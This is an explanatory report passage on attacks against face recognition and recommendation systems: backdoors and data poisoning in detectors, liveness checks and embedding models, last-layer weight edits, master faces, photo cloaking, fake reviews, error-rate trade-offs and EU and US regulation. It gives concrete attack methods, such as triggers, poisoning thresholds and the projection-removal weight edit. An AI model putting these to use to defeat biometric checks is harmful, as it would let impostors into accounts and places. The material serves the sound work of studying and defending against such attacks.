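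Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, described a similar danger for companies that replace staff badges with face recognition. They pointed out that a backdoor can be hard to detect because the model still performs well on normal pictures and only the attacker needs to know the trigger. Some later triggers are less conspicuous than glasses, such as the subtle make-up described in *From Detection to Correction* (2025).

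Most early studies attacked models that choose from a fixed list of people. Modern systems compare embeddings instead, so they can recognise people who were not in the training data. An attacker who poisons the training photographs therefore needs a different plan, because they may not know who will use the finished system.

### One altered model in a chain of several

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on complete face recognition systems in *SoK: On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (2025; accepted for the 2026 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning). The attacker trains the model to give similar embeddings to all faces that carry the same trigger. An accomplice with legitimate access, such as an employee, then enrols while wearing the trigger. Anyone who later wears it can match the accomplice's record.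 Like morphing, this attack requires somebody to enrol with a misleading picture.

The researchers combined two face detectors, two liveness models and five embedding models into 20 systems. They tested 15 attack scenarios, each using one trigger against one part of the system. The triggers included glasses, a small patch, a mask, and stripes across the whole face.

Each kind of model could learn a backdoor with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. Tested separately, the best attacks succeeded 99.6 percent of the time on detectors and 100 percent of the time on liveness and embedding models. But an attacker has to get through the whole system, so the researchers also calculated a survival rate:

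share of marked faces detected × share accepted as live × share of pairs matched.

With a small patch and a backdoor in one of the embedding models, the attack's overall success rate was 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978, or about 20 percent. The embedding model matched nearly every pair it received, but the liveness check had already rejected most of the faces.

A backdoor in the face detector could work in two ways. It could make the detector misplace the eyes, nose and mouth, so that the alignment software twisted the face, or it could make the detector find a face where there was only a printed pattern. The table shows survival rates for the stronger versions of the attacks. Each range covers ten systems, and the two right-hand columns separate the systems by liveness model.

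| Part with the backdoor | Trigger and effect | Survival with AENet | Survival with MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Stripes; misplaces facial features | 82–94% | 1–2% |
| Detector | Stripes; finds a false face | 68–72% | 73–84% |
| Liveness check | Stripes; accepts a false face as live | 19–92% | 18–85% |
| Embedding model | Stripes; matches different people | 36–78% | 35–69% |
| Embedding model | Small patch; matches different people | 18–20% | 20–21% |

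The detector was the best target, but the attack with the highest rates worked only with AENet; MobileNetV2 rejected almost all the twisted faces. The attack that made the detector find false faces was more dependable, with a survival rate of at least 68 percent in all 20 systems.

The exact figures are hard to interpret. Once the researchers had assembled the systems, the unaltered liveness models rejected between 84 and 96 percent of ordinary live faces, so no business could have used the systems. A better liveness check might let through more attackers as well as more genuine users. If it accepted 95 percent of live people wearing the patch, that attack's survival rate would be 0.990 × 0.95 × 0.978, or about 92 percent.

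The stripes also caused false matches in embedding models that had no backdoor. When the researchers altered only the liveness check, an unaltered embedding model matched different people with stripes in about 90 percent of pairs. A backdoor in that embedding model raised the figure to only about 95 percent. The two tests used different photographs, so the comparison is rough, but much of this attack's success seems to come from the stripes themselves. The backdoor mattered more in another embedding model, where the figure was 21 percent without it and 48 percent with it.

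### From digital stripes to a sticky note

The researchers added the triggers in these tests digitally, and a person can't easily wear stripes that cover the face evenly. They also tested some triggers in front of a real camera. A printed pattern that the detector misidentified as a face had a survival rate above 95 percent. The trigger for misplacing facial features worked less reliably because the detector's output flickered between the right and wrong positions.

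In another test, they trained an embedding model to respond to a beige sticky note held in the hand. They photographed ten people over two days. The attack succeeded about 70 percent of the time when both pictures came from the same day, but only about 20 percent when they came from different days, perhaps because the lighting changed. The lower figure is more relevant to a real attack, because an intruder would usually arrive some time after the accomplice enrolled. Three independent attempts at 20 percent would give a 49 percent chance of at least one success, but bad lighting would probably affect all three. Covering two sides of the note, drawing on it or squeezing it could also make the trigger fail.

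The small patch worked as a trigger when it appeared in only 0.05 percent of the training photographs, but failed at 0.01 percent. In a collection of one million, those shares are 500 and 100 photographs. These attacks also relied on false labels. When the researchers added the patch only to one person's photographs and left the labels correct, the attack usually failed, although the much larger mask pattern worked.

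### What the study recommends

For embedding models, Le Roux and colleagues recommend training on many different people and limiting the number of photographs of each. If a collection of one million photographs includes at most 100 of each person, an attacker who labels all the marked photographs as one person can mark no more than 0.01 percent of the collection, the level at which the patch failed.

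The researchers also tested a defence called early identity pruning. A trigger is easier to learn than a face, so the model usually learns the poisoned identity faster than most others. Early in training, the software removes the ten identities that the model learns fastest, one after every 500 batches of photographs. This stopped the backdoor in all five types of embedding model and left ordinary accuracy about the same, although nine of the ten removed identities had not been poisoned. An attacker might get around the defence by spreading the trigger over more than ten identities, but the researchers did not test this.

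The advice for the other parts is less specific. For liveness checks, the researchers recommend existing defences from research on image classifiers. For detectors, the best target in the study, they refer to recommendations in earlier work. An extra check on image quality did not reliably help. In one system, it cut the stripes' survival rate from 71 to 30 percent but raised the patch's from 20 to 51 percent, because the liveness check accepted more of the pictures that passed the quality check.

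### A liveness check with half its photographs poisoned

*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* describes an attack designed to avoid both false labels and visible patterns. The attacker hides the features of one chosen false face, such as a face on a screen, in photographs of live people. The photographs look almost unchanged and keep the correct label, "live". A model trained on them learns to associate the hidden features with live people, and may then accept the chosen false face.

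The attack reached a 100 percent success rate on SiW, one of two public datasets, but only with very heavy poisoning. The table gives the main results, with average error defined as the mean of the share of attacks accepted and the share of genuine faces rejected.

| Dataset and liveness model | Poisoning rate | Average error before | Average error after | Chosen false face accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
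| SiW, STDN | 50% | 12.7% | 19.1% | 100% |
| SiW, PatchNet | 60% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 100% |
| OULU-NPU, PatchNet | 80% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 43% |

An outsider who adds a few pictures to a public collection could not reach these rates, but a dishonest company that supplies the whole collection could. The attack on STDN also increased the average error by half, which an operator might notice. The study shows that poisoned photographs can look normal, but it is weak evidence that small amounts of poisoning are dangerous.

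### Editing the weights directly

An attacker with access to a finished model can plant a backdoor without using training photographs. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) did this by changing only the weights in a model's last layer. Their attack needs a few photographs of the chosen people and some matrix arithmetic. The trigger is the person's own face, so they don't have to wear a special pattern.

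To hide one person, the attacker averages the embeddings of that person's photographs to find their typical direction, v, scaled to length one. The edited layer then removes this direction from every embedding:

new embedding = old embedding − (old embedding · v) × v.

Suppose v is (1, 0, 0) and two photographs of the person have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their similarity is 0.64, all of it from the first number. The edit sets that number to zero, which leaves (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6), and their similarity falls to zero. Other people's embeddings usually have only a small component along v, so the edit barely changes them. The model in the experiments used 512 numbers per embedding, and the edit removes just one direction.

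To make two people match, the attacker removes the difference between their typical embeddings. If these are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both become (0.5, 0.5, 0). This shortens the typical embeddings without shrinking the random differences between photographs, so the attacker also stretches the shared direction by a factor of about 1.4 to restore their length.

Zehavi and colleagues tested the edits on FaceNet. When they hid each of ten celebrities separately, the model failed to match two photographs of the hidden celebrity 97.0 to 98.3 percent of the time. In another test, it matched Morgan Freeman with Scarlett Johansson 98.5 percent of the time. Accuracy on other people usually fell by less than 0.05 percent. Hiding all ten celebrities in one model reduced the success rate for each by at most about one percentage point, so several attackers could edit the same model with little interference.

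Removing glasses or make-up at a border would not stop this attack, and neither would searching for a trigger pattern. The researchers found that the simplest edit leaves a mathematical trace, because the last layer's matrix loses one independent direction for each backdoor, but they also described a way to hide it. An operator who has a trusted copy of the original model could restore its last layer, but would lose any genuine improvements in the edited version.

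### Do master faces match everybody?

A master face is a single picture that matches many people, so an impostor could try it without knowing anything about the victim. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf searched for such pictures with a program that generates faces, counts how many people each one matches, and varies the best ones (*Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, 2021). For three face models, fewer than ten faces together matched over 40 percent of the people in a well-known public dataset.

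Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, point out that the researchers measured success on the same face model and the same people they had used in this search. When Shmelkin and colleagues tested on different people, a face matched 17 to 22 percent of them at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Terhörst and colleagues tested the published pictures on six newer models and three larger datasets. At the same false match rate, the pictures matched only 0.01 to 0.31 percent of people on average, roughly as many as a random stranger's photograph would match.

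Master faces most likely exploit groups of people whom a particular model distinguishes badly. Many of the original pictures showed very old or very young faces. Better models spread people out more evenly, which leaves fewer such groups. A geometric argument supports this. If a model separated everyone perfectly, the best master face could cover 12.5 percent of people when embeddings have two dimensions and 7.5 percent when they have three. With hundreds of dimensions, the share should be tiny.

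These tests show that master faces transfer badly to other models, but an attacker might still make effective ones for a known model. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) repeated the search on newer models and a more racially diverse dataset. Paik and colleagues' 2026 attack on face services avoids some of the transfer problem because the attacker buys access to the targeted service, but it is also far from matching everyone.

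An attacker could in principle use a backdoor to create a master face by training the model to match the trigger with many people, which would remove the need for an accomplice. Le Roux and colleagues tried this, but the success rate never exceeded 15.2 percent and was highest in models that had trained badly.

### Cloaking one's own photographs

People can also poison a face system to protect themselves. Some companies collect photographs from the web without permission and use them to build face search engines. People can resist this by cloaking their photographs, which means making small changes before posting them so that the system associates their name with the wrong embedding. If this works, the system won't recognise them in a later, unaltered picture, such as one from a security camera.

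The technical literature's usual labels are awkward here because the person protecting their privacy is called the attacker and the company that collects the photographs is called the defender.

Fawkes, the best-known cloaking program, alters a photograph to move its embedding towards somebody else's. *Fawkes* (2020) reported at least 95 percent protection in its experiments and 100 percent success against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. But *LowKey* (2021), which introduced a rival program, found that Fawkes was ineffective in every experiment.

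Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the face system. According to *SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), Fawkes is designed for a company that trains a classifier on the cloaked photographs, while LowKey is designed for one that stores their embeddings and matches a new photograph to the nearest one. With LowKey, cloaking therefore alters the stored records, and the model need not be trained on them. LowKey also calculates its changes on several models at once, so that they are more likely to work on an unknown system.

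Suppose a new photograph of a woman has a similarity of 0.2 to her cloaked photographs and 0.3 to a stranger's. The system returns the stranger. But if a friend has posted one unaltered photograph of her, and the new photograph has a similarity of 0.7 to it, the system returns her instead.

### Why a later model can undo the protection

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues argue that no form of cloaking can give lasting protection. Users have to alter their photographs before posting them, and can't change copies that a company has already collected. The company can keep those copies and process them years later with a better model. A new cloaking program doesn't protect the old photographs, so users can't respond to the better model as they could in an ordinary arms race.

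The researchers tested the argument on over 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. An older model misidentified unprotected people 8 percent of the time and people with cloaked photographs 55 to 77 percent of the time. The researchers then ran the cloaking programs on other people's photographs and trained the model to give the original and cloaked versions similar embeddings. After that, cloaking made no difference. They also trained a detector that missed 0.2 percent of cloaked photographs, and 99.8 percent of the photographs it flagged were cloaked.

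Waiting for newer face models also defeated these tools. The updated version of Fawkes fooled the model it targeted every time, but failed against MagFace, a model published before the update. LowKey fooled MagFace but not a face model based on CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey. Switching to the updated Fawkes also did little to protect people who already had photographs altered by the original version. When half of a person's photographs had the original changes and half had the updated ones, the model that the update targeted was wrong only 6 percent of the time.

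The company can preserve accuracy by using its most accurate model first and a more resistant one only when the first model's confidence is low. In the experiments, fewer than 2 percent of unaltered photographs needed both models.

The tests used tidy datasets with one person cloaking at a time, which probably made the company's task easier. However, they counted a search as successful only if the right person came first, while police might look through 50 candidates. Cloaking could still work against a company that never updates its software. But users can't tell whether it is working, and the researchers worry that it encourages cautious people to post photographs they would otherwise keep private. They conclude that people need legal protection instead.

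These results are five years old, but if the argument is right, later models will make old cloaks weaker. The revised version of *Ulixes* (2020), a paper on another privacy program, accepts the criticism and argues for methods that don't depend on poisoning. Croft and colleagues found in 2025 that even a change of cropping software can weaken LowKey's changes. Users can't recalculate those changes for photographs already online.

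### Who could plant a backdoor?

A company that builds a facial recognition system rarely makes every part itself. Le Roux and colleagues identify three routes for an attacker, through outside suppliers of training data, pretrained models, or training as a service. Each route gives the attacker different powers.

Data suppliers can mark photographs and change labels. Zhao and colleagues add that photographs can come from public collections or the open web, and that nobody can realistically inspect millions of them. Many outsiders could therefore contribute a picture, but few could attach a false label to 500 pictures. Limits on photographs per person and early identity pruning are most useful in these cases, because the company still controls the training.

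Suppliers of ready-trained models can do more because they can also edit the weights. Zehavi and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a respected public model, adds a backdoor and publishes the result as an improved version. Some backdoors may weaken if the user trains the model further. In *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024), a simple face backdoor worked 83 percent of the time at first, but only 3 percent after further training and 11 percent after a defence that removes parts of the network. The backdoor was easier to erase because the dataset had only 14 photographs of each person. The paper's main purpose was to make backdoors harder to remove.

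Outsourced training gives the supplier control over the data, the training process and the finished model. *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (2022) notes that many businesses outsource training because they lack the necessary computing power. These businesses may also struggle to check the model they receive.

Backdoors may not be an attractive method for attackers. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls attacks on training data "far from feasible" because attackers often don't know which system they will face. It proposes a patterned mask that needs no backdoor. An accomplice enrols while wearing the mask, and others who wear it can then match that record. In Le Roux and colleagues' tests, this method had a survival rate of 22 to 26 percent, slightly better than the small patch with a backdoor. A criminal who already has an accomplice would gain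 little from also poisoning the model, although a mask is more conspicuous than a patch.

Researchers planted the backdoors themselves in all of these experiments, so the results don't show that criminals or governments have done the same to a facial recognition system in use. A lack of known cases would not be very reassuring, because a backdoor leaves ordinary results unchanged and a successful intruder looks like a normal match in the records.

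## What manipulation costs in integrity and usefulness

Manipulation undermines a system's integrity when it makes the system give the answer the attacker wants. The system also becomes less useful if the attack, or the defence against it, gives genuine users worse results.

Integrity can suffer far more than usefulness. Suppose a shop recommends ten items to each user, and on average three of them suit that user. If an attacker gets one unsuitable product onto every list, displacing one of the ten items at random, the average number of suitable items falls only from 3 to 2.7, but the product's hit ratio rises from zero to 100 percent. The gap is even wider in facial recognition. Accepting one impostor in a million attempts lowers the system's accuracy by only 0.0001 of a percentage point, but that impostor may steal all the money in someone's bank account.

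This affects how researchers should measure robustness. The general method, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, is to compare a recommendation system's performance before and after an attack. If performance means average error, this comparison would have missed Lam and Riedl's promotion attacks, which hardly changed the average. Attacks meant to spoil everybody's recommendations would show up in the average, but Cheng and colleagues consider them less common in practice because they require more of the attacker.

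### Rare attacks and frequent refusals

Attacks on a face check are usually a tiny share of all attempts, so even a small error rate among genuine users produces far more wrongful refusals than there are attacks. A bank might handle 1,000,000 attempts, of which 100 are attacks. If its check catches 95 percent of attacks and wrongly refuses 1 percent of genuine users, it stops 95 attacks and turns away 9,999 genuine users (1 percent of 999,900), or about 105 for each attack stopped.

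In general, the number of genuine people refused for each attack stopped is

f × (1 − p) / (d × p),

where p is the share of attempts that are attacks, d is the share of attacks the check catches and f is the share of genuine people it refuses. Catching every attack instead of 95 percent would only lower the figure from 105 to 100. Halving f would halve it. The share of attacks matters most of all: if 1 percent of attempts were attacks, the same check would refuse about one genuine person for each attack it stopped. A setting that is wasteful in a quiet month may be sensible during a wave of fraud.

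If each refusal takes €2 of staff time to sort out, 105 refusals cost the bank about €210 for each attack it stops. That is cheap for protecting a savings account but expensive for a loyalty card. The figure excludes business lost when customers give up and go elsewhere.

Most services let people try again. If the errors on the two attempts were independent, only about 100 genuine users would fail twice, but an attacker's chance of getting in would rise from 5 to 9.75 percent. Real errors are not independent, because a genuine user with a scratched camera or in a dark kitchen will probably fail again, while an attacker can change the lighting or the mask.

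### Removing accounts

Similar arithmetic applies to fake accounts. If 1 percent of a site's 1,000,000 accounts are fake, a detector that catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine accounts removes 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 genuine ones. Fakes fall to about 0.1 percent of the remaining accounts, but more than half of the removals are mistakes.

To cut mistakes to a tenth of removals while still catching 9,000 fakes, the operator would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. It could also ask suspected users to confirm that they are real before removing them. If 95 percent of the 9,900 wrongly suspected users did so, the site would lose 495 of them, although some people running fake accounts would also pass.

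Published totals of removals don't show how many real people were mistaken for fake ones. TikTok blocked the creation of 549,000 spam accounts in Romania in late 2024. If 1 percent of those had been real people, 5,490 of the blocks would have been mistakes, and the total would be the same. Complaints are an incomplete guide, because people notice when a service closes their account but not when it quietly gives their ratings less weight.

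### What liveness checks cost genuine users

Wrongful refusals by face checks are easier to measure, because testers can ask volunteers to use the checks honestly and count how often they are refused. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports the results of DHS remote identity tests on six active systems, which ask the user to do something, and 12 passive ones.

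DHS set a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each measure. Eight of the passive systems met at least the minimum for refusals of genuine users, but only one did so for missed attacks. So most of these systems were convenient for customers partly because they let too many attackers through. Two of the active systems met the minimum for refusals, and three met it for missed attacks.

The table applies the error rates of three of the systems to the earlier example of 1,000,000 attempts and 100 attacks, assuming the attacks are like those in the test.

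| System | Genuine users refused | Attacks missed | Genuine people refused in the example | Refused for each attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best passive system | Under 0.5% | 1.7% | Under 5,000 | Under 51 |
| Active system that met every minimum | 4.8% | 3.3% | About 48,000 | About 496 |
| Active system that missed no attacks | About 6% | 0% | About 60,000 | About 600 |

Choosing the third system over the second would stop about three more attacks but cause 12,000 more refusals. But the first system beats the second on both measures, so a bank may be able to reduce both kinds of error by choosing a better product.

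Another drawback is the time required. The second system took an average of 23 seconds per attempt, or about 6,400 hours for a million attempts, though 93 percent of its users were satisfied.

These rates may make the products look better than they are. According to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, an earlier DHS test set a target of refusing no more than 1 percent of genuine users, and its 661 volunteers took selfies on phones the suppliers had chosen. A bank's customers, by contrast, use whatever phones they have.

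A liveness check is also only one of several checks that a genuine person must pass. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of 16 systems for matching selfies to identity documents met all the minimum standards and five met the stricter goals. Refusals add up across checks, so if the document check, the matching and the liveness check refused 2, 1 and 5 percent of genuine people independently, about 8 percent would fail at least one.

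### Refusals don't fall evenly

A liveness check can have a low average error rate and still work badly for some groups. Paravision, which supplies passive liveness checks, cites a DHS finding that some active systems made more errors with older users. Paravision benefits from criticism of active systems, but the finding is plausible because some older people find it harder to follow instructions on a small screen.

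An acceptable overall rate could hide such a gap. Suppose 10 percent of customers are older people, and the check refuses them 5 percent of the time and everyone else 0.5 percent of the time. The overall refusal rate would be 0.95 percent, which meets a target of 1 percent, but older people would receive more than half of the refusals.

Small tests can easily miss these differences. If 60 volunteers from one group each made one attempt, a refusal rate of 5 percent would produce three refusals on average, and a rate of 1 percent would produce fewer than one. Even at the 5 percent rate, about one such test in twenty would record no refusals.

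Security, like convenience, can vary between groups. In the NIST results, the false match rate at a single threshold differed by a factor of about 15 between men from different regions of birth. An operator who set the threshold by the average would leave some customers much more exposed than others to an impostor who matches by chance.

### Honest sellers and their customers

Fake ratings take sales from honest competitors and make high ratings less informative. Suppose half of all new products are good, and 80 percent of good products and 20 percent of bad ones earn a high rating. A shopper who picks a highly rated product then has an 80 percent chance of getting a good one. If half of the sellers of bad products buy high ratings, the share of bad products with high ratings rises to 60 percent, and the shopper's chance falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 percent. Shoppers then have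 less reason to trust honest sellers' ratings too, even though those sellers' products haven't changed.

*FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*, on the legal site Inside Privacy, summarises a May 2026 US complaint against Premium Home Service, a business that allegedly advertised invented local repair firms. The owners, employees and relatives allegedly posted five-star ratings for these firms, used pictures of real people to make the reviews convincing, and bought more reviews. According to the complaint, customers who called had to pay a fee or buy a membership before anyone would send a technician, but the business employed no technicians and often failed to find a qualified outsider to do the work.

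Operators may also mislead customers about reviews. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*, reports a settlement between the fashion retailer Shein and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC's allegations covered delivery times and the origin of cotton as well as reviews, so the $100 million doesn't measure the cost of misleading reviews alone. Shein did not admit liability. The order forbids it to suppress negative reviews. Suppressing reviews misinforms customers as much as manipulation does, and it distorts what any system trained on the remaining reviews learns about what people liked. It isn't manipulation as defined here, because the shop is the operator.

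### Experiments, live services and crime

The evidence for the two systems is strong in different places.

| Kind of evidence | Recommendation systems | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Offline experiments | Fake profiles and altered items, tested on public data | Adversarial examples, backdoors and morphs, tested on open models |
| Tests on live or commercial systems | Fake visits to shops and video sites; purchased likes, views and comments | Rebuilt faces sent to a commercial matching service; patterns on a phone held up to a camera |
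| Crime and enforcement | Fake reviews in US complaints; coordinated accounts in Romania | Injected video in Shanghai; morphed photographs in Slovenian passports; a live deepfake in Spain |

The criminal cases involving facial recognition document the wrong decisions. In Shanghai, the tax platform accepted people who were not there, and Slovenian police identified both the owners and the users of the passports. For recommendation systems, investigators have documented the false input much better than its effect on the ranking. The allegations against Premium Home Service, if proven, would establish that the reviews were fake and that customers lost money, but not that the star ratings moved the listings up. In Romania, too, the evidence of coordination is clearer than the evidence that TikTok's recommendations changed.

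Recommendation systems are easier to test on live services than facial recognition is. Researchers can buy likes for their own posts and watch what happens, as the NATO centre's team did. Posing as another customer at a working bank could be a crime, so tests of face checks mostly use volunteers, test accounts or copies of the software.

The methods in the criminal cases are mostly simpler than those in the research. The Shanghai group animated photographs and bypassed a camera, and the review cases involve employees, relatives and paid strangers. The evidence for optimised fake profiles, patterned glasses and planted triggers comes almost entirely from experiments. That could mean criminals don't need these methods, or that their victims haven't recognised them.

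Detectors of fake users have the same gap. *Attacks and Detections in Recommender Systems* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing methods rarely deal with real, unlabelled data, so it is hard to predict how many real customers they would wrongly flag as fake in a working shop.

### Why a success rate is not a frequency

A laboratory success rate measures how often an attack works when someone tries it. The number of successful attacks in the world also depends on how often people try. If criminals attempt an attack ten times a year and it works 90 percent of the time, it succeeds nine times. An attack that works only 2 percent of the time succeeds 200 times if they attempt it 10,000 times. Criminals choose attacks by price, risk and skill, while researchers often choose one because it is new or its target is freely available.

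Reports from operators don't fill this gap, because an operator can count only the attacks it detects. If a bank detects 50 attacks, it has missed about three if its check catches 95 percent of all attacks, but 450 if it catches only 10 percent. The bank would report 50 attacks in either case, and a bank whose check caught nothing would report none.

Checking a random sample of accepted customers can easily miss rare attacks. In the earlier example, five attacks got through among about 990,000 accepted attempts. Investigators who examined 10,000 of these without error would have only about a 5 percent chance of finding any. If they found none, the true rate could still be up to about three impostors per 10,000, or 300 in a million, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

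Comparing two detection methods can give a better estimate of the number of attacks. If one method finds 60 attacks, a second finds 50, and 30 attacks appear in both sets, then the second method found half of the attacks that the first found. If the methods work independently, the second also found about half of all attacks, so there were about 100. Together the methods found 80, which leaves about 20 undetected. The true number would be higher if skilled attackers hid from both methods.

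Outsiders often lack basic information. The DHS test anonymised its results, so the public learned mainly about products whose suppliers chose to announce a success. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that DHS plans to name products in a later round. Even an official audit of a platform may not reach a conclusion. Albert reports that KPMG, which audited TikTok's 2024 risk assessment, said it lacked the information to form an opinion, partly because the European Commission had open proceedings against TikTok and had not explained the criteria behind them.

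### What EU law requires of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act places its main duties to address manipulation on platforms rather than manipulators. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* explains that these duties apply to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Telegram was not subject to them in December 2024, Albert notes, although organisers had used it to direct Georgescu's volunteers.

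Article 34 requires these companies to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks from their algorithms, at least once a year and before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include damage to elections, public health and fundamental rights. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* lists the design of the recommendation system first among the factors a company must consider. The assessment must also cover intentional manipulation, and the legal text in Prighter's *Article 34* mentions "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service". Companies must keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

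Article 35 then requires measures to reduce the risks. In its election guidelines, the European Commission (2024) repeats the legal standard that these measures must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective". This leaves room to weigh the two kinds of loss. A platform could argue that removing 9,900 real people to catch 9,000 fakes is not proportionate, and a regulator could reply that leaving the fakes in place is not effective. Neither article sets an acceptable error rate.

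Outsiders also have difficulty judging whether the measures work. The European Board for Digital Services brings national regulators together. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the Board's first annual report because it expressly avoids assessing whether platforms comply and fails to identify good practices. In *From First to Second Iteration*, the civil society groups Liberties and EPD ask for indicators that would let independent researchers check the effect of the measures. Useful indicators would include the number of genuine accounts a platform removed by mistake and the change in ranking that fake engagement caused.

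### What EU law will require of facial recognition

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers several of the attacks on face systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must include measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components and adversarial examples. Suppliers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

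Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, these duties don't apply to high-risk biometric systems until December 2, 2027. The regulation cites delays in technical standards and national supervision. For systems already on the market by that date, the duties apply only if their design later changes significantly. However, suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, in any case. A police force that installs a face search system in 2027 could have almost three years before it must comply with Article 15.

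Many face checks fall outside this class. The list of high-risk uses in Statewatch's *Annex I* covers "remote biometric identification", which means identifying people without their active involvement, but excludes systems used only for verification. The list therefore includes a live camera search of a crowd, but generally not a bank's selfie check or a phone's face unlock. Yet injected video and live deepfakes, which have been used in real fraud, target verification checks. Other laws on banking, identity documents or data protection may still apply to these checks.

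Article 15 leaves much to interpretation even where it applies. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but gives no number, and it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks. A supplier could declare 99.9 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs without revealing much about how the system performs under attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

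### The US rule on fake reviews

US law goes after the people who create or buy the false input. The FTC's rule on reviews and testimonials took effect on October 21, 2024. As National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) sets out, it prohibits six practices:

- writing, buying or selling fake reviews
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- reviews by company insiders who don't disclose the connection
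- review sites that look independent but belong to the company under review
- suppressing reviews and misrepresenting the rest as complete
- misusing fake signs of popularity, such as purchased followers, likes or views

The FTC can ask a federal court for a penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. If a court counted each of 100 fake reviews as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $5.3 million. That is a serious threat to a seller who can buy 100,000 likes for a few hundred euros, but only if the seller expects to be caught and is within reach of a US court.

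Enforcement began slowly. Through the end of 2025, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) counted one case alleging a violation and FTC warning letters to ten unnamed companies. The pace picked up in 2026. In April, the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement marketed as helping children and teenagers grow taller. The FTC alleged that they offered customers incentives for five-star reviews, had employees write fake ones and used invented social media profiles to post praise. The complaint against Premium Home Service followed in May.

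The rule applies to manipulation of things shoppers can see, such as star ratings, testimonials and follower counts. It does not obviously cover a fake browsing history that only a recommendation system processes, or a product picture altered so slightly that no shopper would notice.
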